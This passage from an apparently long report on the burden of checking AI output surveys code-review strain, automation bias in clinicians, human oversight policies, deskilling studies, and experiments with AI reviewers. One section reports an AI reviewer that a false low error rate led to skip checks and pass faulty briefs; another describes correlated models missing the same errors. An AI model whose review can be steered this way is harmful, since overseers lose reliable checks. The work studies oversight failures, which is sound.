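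Interviewees explained why this takes time. AI systems sometimes add things that nobody asked for, so a reviewer has to find out whether an odd feature is deliberate. One interviewee often asks authors whether they meant to include something, and often the answer is no. Reviewers also used to read a reliable colleague's code quickly and a newcomer's closely. When they don't know how much of the code the colleague wrote or read, that shortcut fails, and one reviewer said "every PR needs to have the exact same scrutiny", as if an intern had written it. (A PR is a pull request.)

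Some errors are hard to see even with close reading. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after merging it. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to know how the parts of a product depend on each other, because the code can still pass its tests.

Feedback also has less lasting effect. A reviewer who explains a mistake to a junior colleague can expect to see it less often, but several interviewees found that authors passed their comments straight to an AI agent. One reviewer blocked a pull request and saw a very similar one a month later. In the survey, 62 percent agreed that reviewing now felt less like a chance to mentor people, and 19 percent disagreed. Reviewing used to make up for some of the time it took by improving authors' skills, and that benefit seems to be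 shrinking.

The survey responses were less negative than the interviews. Respondents reported no significant increase in problems that the author should have caught, and they said authors now ignored their comments or seemed disrespectful of their time less often. Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees because they reviewed the most, so the interviews describe the people under the greatest strain. The survey has a selection problem too, since only 9 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

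Reviewers nevertheless reported fatigue. Fifty-six percent said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and the same share agreed that reviewing drained them more than before. AI review tools hadn't relieved this. Of all respondents, 82 percent had used AI for review, and those who answered questions about its effects mostly said it made their reviews faster and better. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

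### Checking by people outside the firm

Open-source maintainers often receive AI output from people they have never met. The cURL project, whose software transfers data over the internet, used to run a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to Xu and colleagues, the project ended it in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' attention and gave them nothing to act on.

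A bug bounty makes careless reporting profitable when AI can generate reports quickly. Suppose a bounty pays $500, a report takes five minutes to generate, and one report in a hundred is right. The sender earns an average of $5 per report, or $60 an hour. A maintainer who needs an hour to check each report spends 100 hours for every real flaw, while the sender faces no penalty for the 99 wrong reports. Ending the bounty removes the reward for careless reports, but it also removes the reward for researchers who check their findings carefully before sending them.

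Accurate reports also create work. Suppose someone uses AI to scan widely used open-source software and reports 5,000 real flaws to the maintainers. If each flaw took only two hours to confirm, fix and test, the maintainers would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work.

Maintainers would benefit from learning about real flaws, unlike the people who sorted through cURL's false reports. Still, the finder decides how many flaws to report, and the maintainer has to make time to deal with them. Leaving a report unread is risky because an attacker with a similar AI system may find the same flaw.

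Clients and courts can also be left to do the checking. A client who receives a report with an invented reference has to look the reference up or trust it. When a lawyer files a document that cites cases, the judge's staff and the opposing lawyers may each look up the same citations. If the author skips a check, several other people may each end up doing it, without knowing which citations are doubtful.

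Programmers use "technical debt" to describe shortcuts that make later work harder. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that reviews evidence from law, education, publishing and office work, extends the idea to the obligation that builds up when people produce AI output faster than they check it. The debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but someone other than the debtor often bears the burden.

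In the supplier briefing example, the principal is the work of checking the draft and correcting its revenue figure. The interest is the extra work the error causes once the executive has used the briefing. The assistant who skipped the check is the debtor, but the executive and the supplier's staff do much of the extra work.

The debt can keep growing because the worker who creates it may not be the one who bears it, and a worker who bears few of the consequences has little reason to check. Measuring only her time savings would count the checking she skipped as a gain, so *AI Debt* argues for measuring AI's effects across the whole workflow.

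The comparison with a loan is limited because a lender agrees to lend and can demand repayment, while the recipient of an unchecked draft agreed to nothing and may not know that a debt exists. The debt also disappears if nobody ever uses the draft, since nobody then has to correct it. Pollution may be a closer comparison, since a factory also saves money by leaving the harm to people who had no say.

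### Do checkers get paid for it?

Nolan mentions reports of freelancers whom clients hire, often at premium rates, to fix sloppy text, clumsy code and awkward images that AI has produced. Freelancers can charge for this because it is a separate job. The reports are anecdotal and don't show how much of this work there is, or whether it replaces better-paid work creating text or images.

Employees usually check AI output as part of their existing job. Glean found that they do this without a dedicated budget, workflow or owner. In the study of code reviewers, one interviewee said leaders assume AI can do a task in 40 minutes, but reviewing is "not factored into anything". Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and meeting that target may count for more in a performance review than reading other people's code carefully.

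A salaried reviewer who is given more to check gets no extra pay, so the time has to come from their other work or their own hours. In the same survey, 28 percent said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time. Reviewers who finish those tasks in the evening give up their own time. If they leave the tasks undone, the employer loses that work, although it may look like poor performance by the reviewer.

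Open-source volunteers are often not paid for the extra hours. Bug bounties pay the person who reports a flaw, not the maintainer who has to check whether it is real.

Catalini and colleagues predict that income will move toward people who can verify AI work. Premium rates for clean-up would fit that prediction, but a premium for a few freelancers is weak evidence of a general rise in pay. The surveys of checking hours don't show whether people who check more earn more. In Zapier's survey, 25 percent of workers who spent at least five hours a week fixing AI output said that poor output had damaged their professional credibility, compared with 18 percent of other workers. Those who did more fixing probably also used AI more, and so had more chances for an error to get through.

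## Do human and machine reviewers catch the errors?

When workers, colleagues and clients check AI output, they protect the next reader only if they find mistakes. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in AI output, or by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting the errors that reviewers miss. Many of these experiments are in medicine, where cases often have a known right answer.

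### People who defer to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Over-trust can cause it, but a person who knows the system's true error rate may still adopt its answer, because disagreeing takes effort and requires an argument.

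The clearest estimate in that review comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

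| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, probably because experienced radiologists have firmer opinions to weigh against the suggestion, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, because the middle column includes any help from correct suggestions.

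Training in AI doesn't seem to stop physicians from missing its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model. Some got advice that contained errors and the rest got error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, about 14 percentage points higher than the others. Their top-choice diagnosis was also correct more often, by 18.3 percentage points.

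*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. It also cites evidence that people defer more to AI when answers are harder to confirm independently. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't eliminate the harm.

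Some of this deference has little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate under either label. A reviewer who sees a colleague's conclusion before forming her own is probably open to the same influence.

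### Why some trials find so little of it

Other experiments found much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether more than 25 percent of the cells were tumour cells. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Under time pressure, wrong advice misled them just as often, but the resulting estimates were less accurate.

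The rate was lower still in a randomised trial of an AI system that helps pathologists read lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6 percent of observations, and that assistance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5.

These percentages count every assessment, including those where the AI was right, so they depend on how often the AI errs as well as on how people respond. The inexperienced radiologists misread about 80 percent of the mammograms that carried a wrong suggestion. Because 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, these misreadings made up about 24 percent of all their readings. If only 2 percent of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded the same way, the figure would have been 1.6 percent. A low overall rate can therefore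 come from careful reviewers, or from accurate AI and reviewers who accept almost everything. To show whether people catch errors, a study has to report the share of wrong suggestions they accept.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. One group followed incorrect advice in 9.0 percent of cases and the other in 3.9 percent, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reviewer who rejects a correct figure wastes time and may replace it with a wrong one.

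### When a human reviewer improves on the AI

Employers need to know whether a person and an AI system together do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so they are a reasonable stand-in for review.

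The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

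Two tasks from a single research project show the pattern. The same AI accuracy led to opposite results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

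Most of these experiments used older AI systems. In October 2026 the same team repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers may change, but the pattern matches the earlier one. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, found a similar pattern. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with ordinary resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they didn't outperform the AI alone.

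A short calculation, which is not in either paper, explains why reviewers find it harder to add anything as AI improves. Let a be the share of AI answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers she spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × f

If a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and the AI is right 73 percent of the time, she can wrongly change up to 18 percent of its right answers before she does more harm than good. If the AI is right 97 percent of the time, she can wrongly change only about 1.5 percent. Lijo's model of checking assumed that reviewers never raise a false alarm, an assumption that matters a great deal when the AI is very accurate.

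Averages like these don't show whether a particular job needs a reviewer. A rare error may do far more harm than a reviewer wrongly changing a correct answer, and the studies mostly measure accuracy on small, separate decisions. A person reviewing a contract can also ask the client for information that isn't in the file.

### Does a rule requiring human oversight help?

Many organisations and laws respond to AI errors by requiring a person to review the output. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do the job the policies assign them, because they defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and can't reliably tell which is which. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can justify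 adopting a faulty system by pointing to the person who reviews it, and the agency and the vendor can shift blame to that person when something goes wrong.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

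Fahn and Li, writing for a University of Hong Kong research centre, cite evidence that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it, because another careful check seems less useful. If so, a company that adds an AI reviewer may weaken the human review that follows.

The usual reply to Green is that oversight works when reviewers have enough time, information and skill, and fails when they don't. The experiments support much of this. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds improved on it by 17 percentage points, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. People defer more to the AI when they can't easily confirm its answer, which is a shortage of information. The pathology experts made worse errors when they had less time.

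Field evidence is a little more encouraging than the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors were given a chatbot's assessments of their patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the assessments, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the chatbot. This result doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

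The reply to Green holds only where the conditions are met, and naming a reviewer in a policy does not create those conditions. At the software company with the doubling target, the load per reviewer doubled and a third of changes went through with no human review. Even the very experienced radiologists, who had good reason to read carefully, missed more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable because an organisation can meet it by planting a few known errors in real work and counting how many its reviewers find.

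### An AI reviewer that believed what it was told

Many organisations now use AI systems to check AI output, as that software company did for 84 percent of its changes. Lijo tested how such a reviewer responds to information about the work it checks. In October 2026 he had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review one-page financial briefs. Each gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Some contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up any figure in the company's official filing.

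The instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs had an error (27/600). The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the stated error rate was 2 percent, and checked all nine figures in every review when the rate was 10 percent or more. In 96 percent of reviews it checked either nothing or everything, although a partial check would have had some value. A single look-up caught about a third of the planted errors.

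Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs of which 30 percent had an error, and varied what it was told about the drafter:

| Stated error rate (true rate 30%) | Average look-ups per brief | Briefs with a wrong figure after review |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 9 | 0 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat such claims as unverified | 2.1 | 17.5% |

With the false 3 percent figure, the reviewer let nine of the 12 faulty briefs through. Skipping the full check was sensible given that figure, because a 3 percent chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes a full check would take. The reviewer also didn't get worse at recognising errors. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up the line that exposed it, and it never looked up that line in the briefs it let through.

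Telling the AI reviewer to distrust the stated error rate helped very little. In 26 of 40 reviews it called the figure unverified but checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, but warning the reviewer about it did not. An organisation that gives its AI reviewer an optimistic error rate, or a note that a draft has "already passed testing", should probably delete it.

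The experiment used one model, planted errors and costs written into the instructions, so it doesn't directly measure how people review. But it shows that an AI reviewer can repeat the pattern Lijo predicted for over-trusting workers, who look faster and let more errors through. Lijo also measured the value of review when the drafts were good. A cheaper model wrote 140 briefs without making any errors of its own, and having Sonnet review its drafts took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, with no gain in accuracy.

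### Letting the AI say what needs checking

Another approach uses AI to reduce how much people have to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models in three set-ups on six document tasks from financial services, including extracting terms from fund documents, screening names against a list and summarising long filings. In the first set-up, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item. The third added a pass in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it.

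Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would check the lowest-confidence items first. He set the cut-off on half of the cases so that no more than 1 percent of items would remain wrong, then tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Items right before review | Share a person must review | Error limit held | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
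| Same, then checks itself | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain tool needs full review because it gives the reviewer no basis for skipping anything. Asking for citations and confidence halved the work but broke the error limit in three cases out of 20. Self-checking cut the share needing review a little further and broke the limit in four. That difference of one case in 20 is too small to show that either set-up holds the limit better, though Ahuja singles out self-checking as the one that failed to hold it. It is clearer that self-checking took nearly twice as long and made the answers no more accurate.

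The 49 percent depends on how closely stated confidence tracks correctness, and the correspondence was weak. A randomly chosen right item had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For summaries the figure was 52 percent, so a reviewer of summaries should ignore the confidence scores. The citations were sounder, since 93 percent of the quoted passages appeared in the source, although a passage can appear there without supporting the claim attached to it.

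No people took part, and the calculation assumes that every reviewed item is correct afterwards. If 5.2 percent of all items start out wrong and the unreviewed half accounts for 1 percentage point of that, the reviewed half accounts for the other 4.2 points. If reviewers miss a third of the errors in their half, 1.4 points remain there, and the final error rate is 2.4 percent instead of 1 percent.

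### AI reviewers in open-source projects

GitHub released an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, and human maintainers decide whether to merge them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers who started using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who didn't, across 3,937 projects.

Maintainers who adopted the tool then reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests. People submitted many more changes in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, and then fewer than in projects without the tool. Submissions from automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules, kept rising. At any given moment, a person's pull request was about 4 percent more likely to be accepted if Copilot had reviewed it, while one from an automated account was about 21 percent less likely.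 The advantage was smaller for larger changes.

The AI reviewer therefore sped up part of the work but also brought in more of it. How many errors it caught is unknown. Xu and colleagues treat merging as a rough sign of quality, but a maintainer may merge a change quickly because they saw an AI comment and stopped reading. Maintainers also chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who expected more submissions may have been more likely to adopt it, which could explain some of the added work.

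### Judging work that has no answer key

A revenue figure is right or wrong regardless of who checks it, but many reviewers have to judge whether an idea is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

Building the test was difficult because the researchers often disagreed. When they scored proposals separately, they agreed on the better one an estimated 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they discussed their scores in pairs, counting only judgments they were confident about. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, on which human agreement was an estimated 77 percent.

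The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50 percent about one time in 18, so even this result is weak evidence of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A reader who commented on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That may be right, but reviewers at work often lack those resources too.

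These models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and coding, where they can be trained on problems with definite answers. The test suggests that these gains don't automatically carry over to judging proposals. An organisation that uses an AI system to screen grant applications or strategy papers should compare the system's choices with experts' choices before relying on it.

### Why two models can miss the same error

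Adding a second AI reviewer helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's. Suppose an AI system gets 5 percent of figures wrong and an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of those errors. If the misses are independent, 0.5 percent of figures are still wrong after review, and a second reviewer of the same quality would cut that to 0.05 percent.

Now suppose half of the errors have a cause that misleads the reviewers too. All of those errors, 2.5 percent of figures, get through, along with a tenth of the rest, so 2.75 percent of figures are still wrong. A second reviewer lowers that only to about 2.5 percent. But the file shows two approvals, and a person who sees them may feel entitled to check less.

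Models can make the same errors for several reasons. Developers train them on overlapping text, so a widespread false belief can end up in all of them. They have similar weaknesses, such as the trouble with images that Kelly and colleagues found across models from several companies. They may also work from the same documents. If someone mistakenly gives both the writing model and the reviewing model last year's accounts, the reviewer will confirm last year's figure.

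Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors but probably doesn't remove it. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different model family audit their 2026 analysis, but they warn that different families may still make similar errors. Agreement can also hide a mistake in the answer key. One of Ahuja's keys wrongly marked two models as incorrect, and a third model looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All of his automatic checks had passed, and he noticed only because the result seemed implausible.

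### Work that a machine can check exactly

Some checks don't depend on a reviewer's judgment. Software tests run a program and compare the result with the expected one. But a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and there are about 10^24 possible ten-byte inputs alone. A formal proof can cover every possible input.

Anthropic and Theorem based their proofs for 123 libraries on existing *fuzzing* tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language account of the project, explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that the program would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, and in the process found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

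A proof checker doesn't tire or have automation bias, and a false claim about Claude's reliability wouldn't change its result. However, its guarantee covers only the property that was proved, so a library proved never to crash can still return the wrong answer.

Most office work has no equivalent. Fahn and Li name strategy, research synthesis, policy analysis and consulting recommendations as work that nobody can formally verify, along with much of software design. Many documents combine parts that software can check exactly with parts that it can't:

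| Work | What ordinary software can check exactly | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Financial report | Totals, balances, figures against filings | Whether the forecast's assumptions are reasonable |
| Legal brief | Whether a quotation matches the published ruling | Whether the ruling supports the argument |
| Consulting report | Whether the references exist | Whether the advice suits the client |
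| Staff appraisal | Dates and required sections | Whether it is fair and accurate |
| Meeting summary | Names against the attendance list | Whether it left out what mattered |

Organisations sometimes give exact calculations to a language model anyway. In Ahuja's tests, the models did worst at reconciliation, where they had to add 15 to 24 transactions to an opening balance and compare the result with the closing balance. They got about 80 percent of the items right. A spreadsheet formula would instantly get them all right, provided somebody had entered the transactions correctly.

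It would make sense to leave the middle column to ordinary software and save people's attention for the right-hand one. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which gives this some support. The result is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

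## Does working with AI wear away the ability to check it?

Having people check AI output works only if they know enough to judge it. Checking a contract takes much of the same knowledge as drafting one, and lawyers gain much of that knowledge by drafting. When AI writes the drafts, lawyers get less practice.

*Deskilling* means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to exercise it. An office assistant who has written supplier briefings for years may get worse at judging them once she stops writing them. A newcomer who has only edited AI drafts may never learn what a good briefing contains. Either may also still be able to spot a wrong figure but stop looking for one. Refresher practice would help the experienced assistant and training would help the newcomer, but neither would do much for someone who has stopped looking for errors.

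Most studies take the AI away and measure how well people do the task themselves. This is a good measure of checking ability when the checker has to redo part of the work. For example, if an AI system misses a growth in a patient's bowel, the doctor will find it only by searching as she would without AI. It is a worse measure when recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding one. Regular users may also learn where AI tends to fail, which a test without AI can't measure. None of the studies below had long-term AI users search for planted errors in AI output, so their evidence about checking is indirect.

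### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

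| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral.

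The last row of the table is hard to explain by deskilling alone. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises detection by about 8 points, yet these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had before they got it, though that difference could be due to chance. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that trials exaggerate AI's benefit because they compare it with doctors whose unaided work AI has already made worse.

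Other details also weaken the case for lost skill. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones did not change. The detection rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7 percent, which often happens by chance when a group starts unusually high.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over an average of 28 years, especially since they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. A change of habit seems more likely. In experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

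In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe such a change as *skill reallocation*. Unlike automation bias, which affects a single decision, reallocation happens over months, as doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and attend more to other parts of the job. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and two of his colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions.

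### A trial that found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial has since tested whether the effect lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure here was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

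| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did no better with AI and no worse afterwards. The less experienced doctors found more polyps only while they had it. The apparent improvement in their 36.3 percent figure disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations.

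The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors still had their skill but were using it less. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that loses its AI system than for one that keeps it, where doctors would search less carefully for as long as they had the system.

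The Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and they were also gaining ordinary experience during their roughly two years in the trial, which could hide a decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The Polish study estimated a 31 percent fall, though for a different measure.

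### Keeping a skill but not using it

People can stop using a skill within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one, participants solved 11 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had had the assistant solved 71 percent of these, and the others 77 percent.

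The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent, although they had done about as well as everyone else on a pretest. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The users chose their own approach, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

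The people without AI may have done better because they had just had more practice, or because the AI users had become used to quick answers and were less willing to work. Both explanations are likelier than adults forgetting fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. But if using AI does make people less willing to persist, that would matter for checking, because a checker has to keep looking without knowing whether there are any errors to find.

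In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it at work. They reported that their mental effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them.

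Having AI do the work and people check it would be a reasonable division of labour if people put the effort they save into checking. But THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that workers with more confidence in the AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to think more critically. If confidence causes these differences, fading skill could also reduce checking, because a worker who no longer trusts her own judgment has less reason to question the AI's.

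The survey can't establish this. Workers rated their own critical thinking, and they may have been confident in the AI because they were using it for easy tasks, where less checking is sensible. According to The Decoder, the researchers also warn of an "irony of automation", in which AI takes over routine tasks and leaves people fewer chances to exercise judgment. A single survey can't test that prediction because it concerns how skills change over time.

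### Learning something new with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half of the developers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

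Shen and Tamkin designed the quiz around the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. It tested whether developers could find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind the library, but did not ask them to write code. The quiz therefore resembles checking AI output more closely than most tests of unaided work do.

Developers who used AI scored on average about 4 points lower on a 27-point test, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 percent difference. They weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because developers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for developers with AI. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and AI users scored lower at every level of experience. Senior developers may therefore also learn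 less about a new tool if AI does their first tasks with it.

Some AI users learned a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
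| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who kept asking the AI to find and fix problems scored lowest and were also the slowest. They performed the steps of checking but left the thinking to the AI. Those who had the AI write the code and then asked it follow-up questions otherwise worked almost the same way as people who delegated everything.

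Developers without AI took about 23 minutes on average, so those who learned well with AI saved almost no time. Those who had AI write everything saved about three and a half minutes and scored 39 percent. When work requires learning, an employer who counts on AI to save time may therefore be giving up the learning.

These groups are very small, and the more curious or capable developers may have chosen the more demanding approaches. The experiment lasted about an hour, and the developers did not need to know the library afterwards. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, answered questions in a chat. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect, because agents leave the person with less to do.

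Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people acquire an elite skill, found that newer cohorts practise differently from earlier ones in a way consistent with AI use, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the change.

### The Missing Junior Loop

If beginners learn less, there will eventually be fewer experts to check AI output. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, people build up a stock of expertise by doing routine work. A junior accountant who reconciles hundreds of accounts learns what a suspicious entry looks like, and ten years later she can review other people's accounts. A firm that gives the reconciliations to AI saves her wages now but loses the reviewer she would have become.

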